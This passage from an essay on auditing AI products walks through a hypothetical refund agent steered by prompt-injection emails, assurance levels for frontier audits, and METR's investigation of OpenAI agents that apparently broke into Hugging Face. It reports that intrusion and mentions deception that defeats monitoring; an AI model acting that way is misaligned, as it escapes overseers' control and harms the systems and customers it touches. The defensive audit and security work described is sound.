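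| Business rules across accounts, sessions and time | What can someone gain by repeating, splitting or reordering permitted steps? | Written rules and complete transaction records | Policies, code, records and several test accounts | Business logic flaws |
| Model behaviour | How does the model behave with safeguards on and off? | Success rates for stated versions | An interface with switchable safeguards | Dependence on a single filter |
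| Training data and suppliers | What did other companies build, and can they change it? | Contracts, change notices, data samples | Suppliers' cooperation | Inherited weaknesses, unannounced changes |
| Monitoring and incident response | Who would notice harm, and how soon? | Staff instructions, alerts, incident records | Logs and staff interviews | Flaws of oversight |
| Risk decisions | Who accepted each remaining risk, and why? | Decision records, rejected bug reports | Managers and internal files | Risks without an owner, outdated assumptions |

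The auditor should start with the product's purpose, because if she starts with the code, she may only check whether it follows the specification. She can then identify abuse cases, which describe how someone could profit from a feature, such as by claiming a refund while keeping the goods, and follow each one through the rest of the audit.

A trust boundary is a point where data from someone the shop doesn't control reaches something that will act on it. A customer's email crosses one when the agent reads it. The agent's request for a refund crosses another when it reaches the payment system, since the email may have influenced the request. The auditor looks for a check at each boundary. She also needs the logs to see where the data actually went, because a diagram shows only where the engineers think it goes.

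To check tool permissions, an auditor can assume that an attacker controls every word the model produces and ask which actions the tools would still block. The auditor then doesn't need to estimate how often prompt injection succeeds. If a shop's refund tool sends money to any card the model names, the shop has a design flaw even if the model has never named a wrong card.

Business rules probably take the most work. For every limit, the auditor should identify the unit it applies to and ask how easily a customer can get another unit. Sending another message takes no effort, opening another account may require only a new email address, and getting past a daily limit requires waiting. With full records, the auditor can also add up the refunds on each order and list the orders where the total exceeds the price. That would reveal every case where a customer used the per-message limit to get back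 more than they paid, including cases nobody had reported.

An audit would have to test the model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose an email meant to steer a shop's AI agent works in 40% of tries with the filter off and 1% with it on (invented figures). The shop then depends almost entirely on the filter. An email that gets past it would work about 40% of the time, so the limits on the agent's tools matter much more than the 1% rate suggests.

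The shop rents its model, so it can't show the auditor the training data. Even the supplier may not know the data well. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* (2024), developers usually evaluate training data only shallowly because there is so much of it. The auditor can still check whether the supplier must warn the shop before changing the model. She should list the training data as unexamined, so that readers don't mistake a gap in the audit for a good result.

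To examine monitoring, she could ask staff how they would discover a particular loss. With the managers' permission, she could also make several small refunds on a test order and see whether anyone notices.

The last part separates risks that managers knowingly accepted from risks they never saw. Managers might reasonably tolerate $5,000 of fraud a year to give honest customers quick refunds. But if they approved the limit because they thought the shop could lose at most $200 per order, their decision was based on a false assumption.

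### The refund agent under audit

Applied to the refund agent, this scope would cover all four faults:

| Fault | Part of the audit that finds it | What a bounty hunter would probably find | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking order page (a) | Data flows and trust boundaries | The leaking page | One ownership check shared by all order pages |
| Steerable agent (b) | Tool permissions and model behaviour | A prompt injection that works on the current version | Authority checked outside the model |
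| Limit per message (c) | Business rules | Several refunds on one order, without knowing whether the shop meant to allow them | A limit per order |
| No review of small refunds (d) | Monitoring and risk decisions | Nothing directly | Sampled review of small refunds |

A good bounty could therefore find three of the four, and might find the leaking page and the prompt injection sooner than an annual audit would. The audit helps most with the last two. The auditor can read the policy to check whether the limit per message is a programmer's mistake or the shop's rule. She can also find the review rule without waiting for a hunter to submit a chain of faults that leads the shop to it.

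The first redesign would track the total refunded on each order. That total could never exceed the order's price, and any request that would take it above $200 would go to a person. On the $250 order, the agent could refund $200 by itself. Staff would handle a request for the remaining $50, and the system would refuse a request for another $200. The most the shop could lose on that order without human approval would fall from $1,000 in the example to $200.

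However, a customer who makes false claims on ten orders could still collect $2,000. The shop therefore also needs a limit per customer over, say, 90 days. Since one person can open several accounts, it might also count refunds by payment card or delivery address. This could inconvenience families and housemates who share an address, so the managers would have to decide how much fraud to tolerate to avoid that.

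The second redesign enforces the refund rules in ordinary code instead of relying on the model. The agent could request a refund, but the refund tool would check that the order belongs to the customer, that the money goes back to the card used for the purchase and that the total stays within the limits. The tool would have to check and record each refund in one step, or two simultaneous requests might both pass. A steering email could still lead to an undeserved refund of up to $200, but it couldn't change the limit or send the money to somebody else.

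The third redesign adds a sampled review of small refunds. If staff check a random 5% of them, someone who gets five false refunds on different orders has only a 23% chance of having at least one reviewed (1 − 0.95⁵). For someone who gets fifty, the chance is 92%. With 10,000 small refunds a month and three minutes per check, the review would take 25 hours of staff time a month. These volumes are invented, but they show that random review can reveal large-scale fraud with fairly little staff time and is poor at catching a customer who gets only a few false refunds.

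The shop should therefore also send unusual patterns to staff, such as a customer's third refund in a month. Reviewers need to see the customer's whole refund history, because a reviewer who sees only a single $200 refund on a $250 order would find it reasonable and approve it.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same scope can support very different conclusions, depending on how thoroughly each auditor checks the company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies developing the most capable models. Its cost estimates are very uncertain, and its dates for the higher levels depended on companies and funders investing soon.

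| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, switchable safeguards, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | A partial view inside key systems, log samples, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
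| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

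The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The difference matters a lot for design flaws, because an auditor at AAL-1 accepts most of the company's statements, while one at AAL-2 bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she has gathered herself.

In the shop, an AAL-1 auditor could find the missing review of small refunds if her documents included the staff instructions. But if the instructions required a weekly check that busy staff had stopped doing, she would probably report that the shop had a control. An AAL-2 auditor could discover that the checks had stopped by interviewing staff and asking for last month's checks.

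A higher level doesn't automatically bring business rules into the audit. The paper focuses on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Fraud counts as misuse, but the paper is mainly about large-scale harm from frontier systems. An auditor could thoroughly verify a laboratory's defences against weapons research without learning anything about the refund limits of a shop that pays to use its model.

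### METR's six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shows how much depends on the terms of access. Two of the three investigators were METR employees, and the third was a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation covered one incident and had a narrower purpose than an audit, but an auditor would face many of the same problems.

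OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators. It first gave them about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR says the later visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. An audit contract should therefore give the auditor the right to return and request more data, since she can't know on the first day which records will matter.

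METR also checked whether its data were complete by taking 100 random messages and searching its transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this, it estimated that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity, although many transcripts had small gaps.

The refund agent's auditor could do something similar by taking 100 random refunds from the bank's records and looking for each in the agent's log. If the log omitted 5% of refunds, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one omitted refund. An auditor who checked only entries from the log could not find the omissions.

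The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. This work used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. Computing alone can cost as much as a whole AAL-1 audit, at least when there is this much evidence.

The agreed scope left out several questions about design: whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how the agents' behaviour arose in training and whether the planned repairs were adequate. METR could describe in detail what the agents did, but it could not say whether OpenAI had corrected the cause. The investigators couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

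Shortly before it began work at OpenAI, METR called for investigators in such cases to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR had extensive transcripts and interviews but couldn't run every model involved or search the training data.

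METR says that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from omissions noted in the text. A similar statement is a sensible minimum for an audit, because readers can't judge a redaction they don't know about.

### Annual audits under Illinois law

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The requirement is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. California and New York also regulate frontier developers but don't require independent audits, according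 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Her report must assess the developer's internal controls, explain any material failure to comply, and describe her methods and the information she reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials can also request the report, but the law doesn't explicitly give them the right to see the redacted parts.

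These terms are strong in some respects, but the law mainly requires a check on compliance. Developers must write their own framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. The auditor checks whether they followed it and met the law's other requirements. If a developer chooses a poor threshold and applies it consistently, the auditor may find that it complied, even though the framework has a design flaw.

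The law reduces this danger somewhat by requiring frameworks to address how the developer incorporates outside standards and uses third parties to assess its mitigations. A capable auditor may also criticise a weak threshold when she assesses internal controls. But the law doesn't expressly require her to decide whether the framework is good enough.

The refund agent would be far outside the law's scope. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The shop also didn't train the model. It makes sense for a law aimed at catastrophes to leave out refund policies, but a clean Illinois audit isn't evidence that products built on the audited model have sound business rules.

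A company that skips its audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A $1 million penalty is no more than the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit and at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may do more than the fine to make companies comply.

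Congress could still change these duties before they begin. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. One of them, Lori Trahan, released an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text wasn't public at the end of November. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that on 1 December a Utah legislator was still criticising the proposal's three-year ban on state rules.

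Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own if the state designates those rules as equivalent and they require independent audits at least as strict in substance. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 asks for external audits, but CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* describes the accord as voluntary and non-binding.

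### Objections to audits

Critics can fairly object that AI products change too quickly for an audit to stay accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes examining each part of a company or product as often as it changes. An auditor might review a company's management once a year, examine major releases when they happen and monitor the product's behaviour automatically.

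The refund agent's audit report should name the model version, instructions, tool permissions and refund rules it covers. If any of these changed, the shop would have to repeat the relevant tests. Many of the tests would be easy to automate, such as trying to get a refund larger than the price of the order. Staff behaviour can also change even if the software doesn't, so somebody would have to keep checking that the reviews take place.

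Cost is a serious problem for small companies. At $750 per exploited order, a $300,000 AAL-1 audit would cost the shop as much as 400 frauds. But the shop doesn't need a frontier audit. Two specialists working for five days at a hypothetical rate of $1,500 a day each would cost $15,000, as much as 20 frauds. They could start with refunds, permissions and staff reviews, and leave the model's internals to its developer. If that is still too expensive, the shop could lower the agent's limit or require approval for every refund.

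Auditors paid by the company they audit have a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. The Illinois law bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the results. But the developer chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor may worry about losing the next contract if her report is harsh.

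The paper proposes public disclosure of contracts and financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that supervises auditors. At AAL-3, audit funding must come from someone other than the audited company. Auditors can still feel pressure from a company that doesn't pay them. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it says concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and disclosing this influence helps readers weigh them. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure more than another rule about fees.

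Any audit can become a checklist, including one with the eight parts above. An auditor who asks whether the shop has a refund limit will hear yes and learn almost nothing. She should ask how much money one person can obtain in a day without approval, then try to exceed that amount on a test copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends combining document review with adversarial testing, and letting auditors change their methods and scope as they learn more. Such changes make audits harder to compare, but auditors could still use a standard report that lists the same eight parts and what they tried in each.

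There may also be too few qualified auditors. The technology trade group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent AI audits exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* partly supports this view, stating that auditing as it defines it did not exist at the end of 2025. It recommends accrediting auditors and combining specialists from several organisations. The delay until 2028 gives Illinois some time, but a rushed expansion could produce the checklist audits that critics fear. The shortage may be easier to solve for business logic, because experienced fraud investigators and accountants already know how people exploit refund rules.

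### What bounty reports can add

A company can use bounty reports to decide where an audit should begin. The auditor should group old reports by cause and look for repeated repairs of the same kind. If ten prompt injections all end in an unauthorised refund, she should probably examine the refund tool before testing more malicious emails. She should also read unpaid feedback, customer complaints and reports that triage staff closed as "informative" or "expected behaviour", since these may describe faults in the specification itself.

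After the redesign, a bounty can test whether the repair works. The shop could provide a test copy of the system with fake money and offer one reward for getting back more than an order's price and another for sending a refund to the wrong card. Each reward is for breaking a specific rule, by any method, so hunters don't have to guess what the shop intended.

A lack of reports is informative only if enough people looked for flaws. If each hunter again has a 1% chance of finding a remaining flaw, there is an 82% chance that 20 independent hunters all miss it, but only a 13% chance that 200 do. The shop should record how many people tried and roughly how long they spent, as Anthropic did in its jailbreak bounty.

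Running both also gives a rough estimate of what remains hidden. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two separate catches, and an auditor can do the same with faults. Suppose the audit finds 12 design flaws and the bounty finds 8, with 4 in common. The audit found half of the bounty's flaws, so if it found half of all the flaws, there are about 24:

12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24

Together the two searches found 16 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 8 or so undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all the flaws are equally easy to find. In practice some flaws are easier to find than others, and when both searches tend to find the same easy ones, the estimate is too low. A bounty has almost no chance of finding flaws like the missing staff review, so the auditor should leave those out of the calculation and report them separately.
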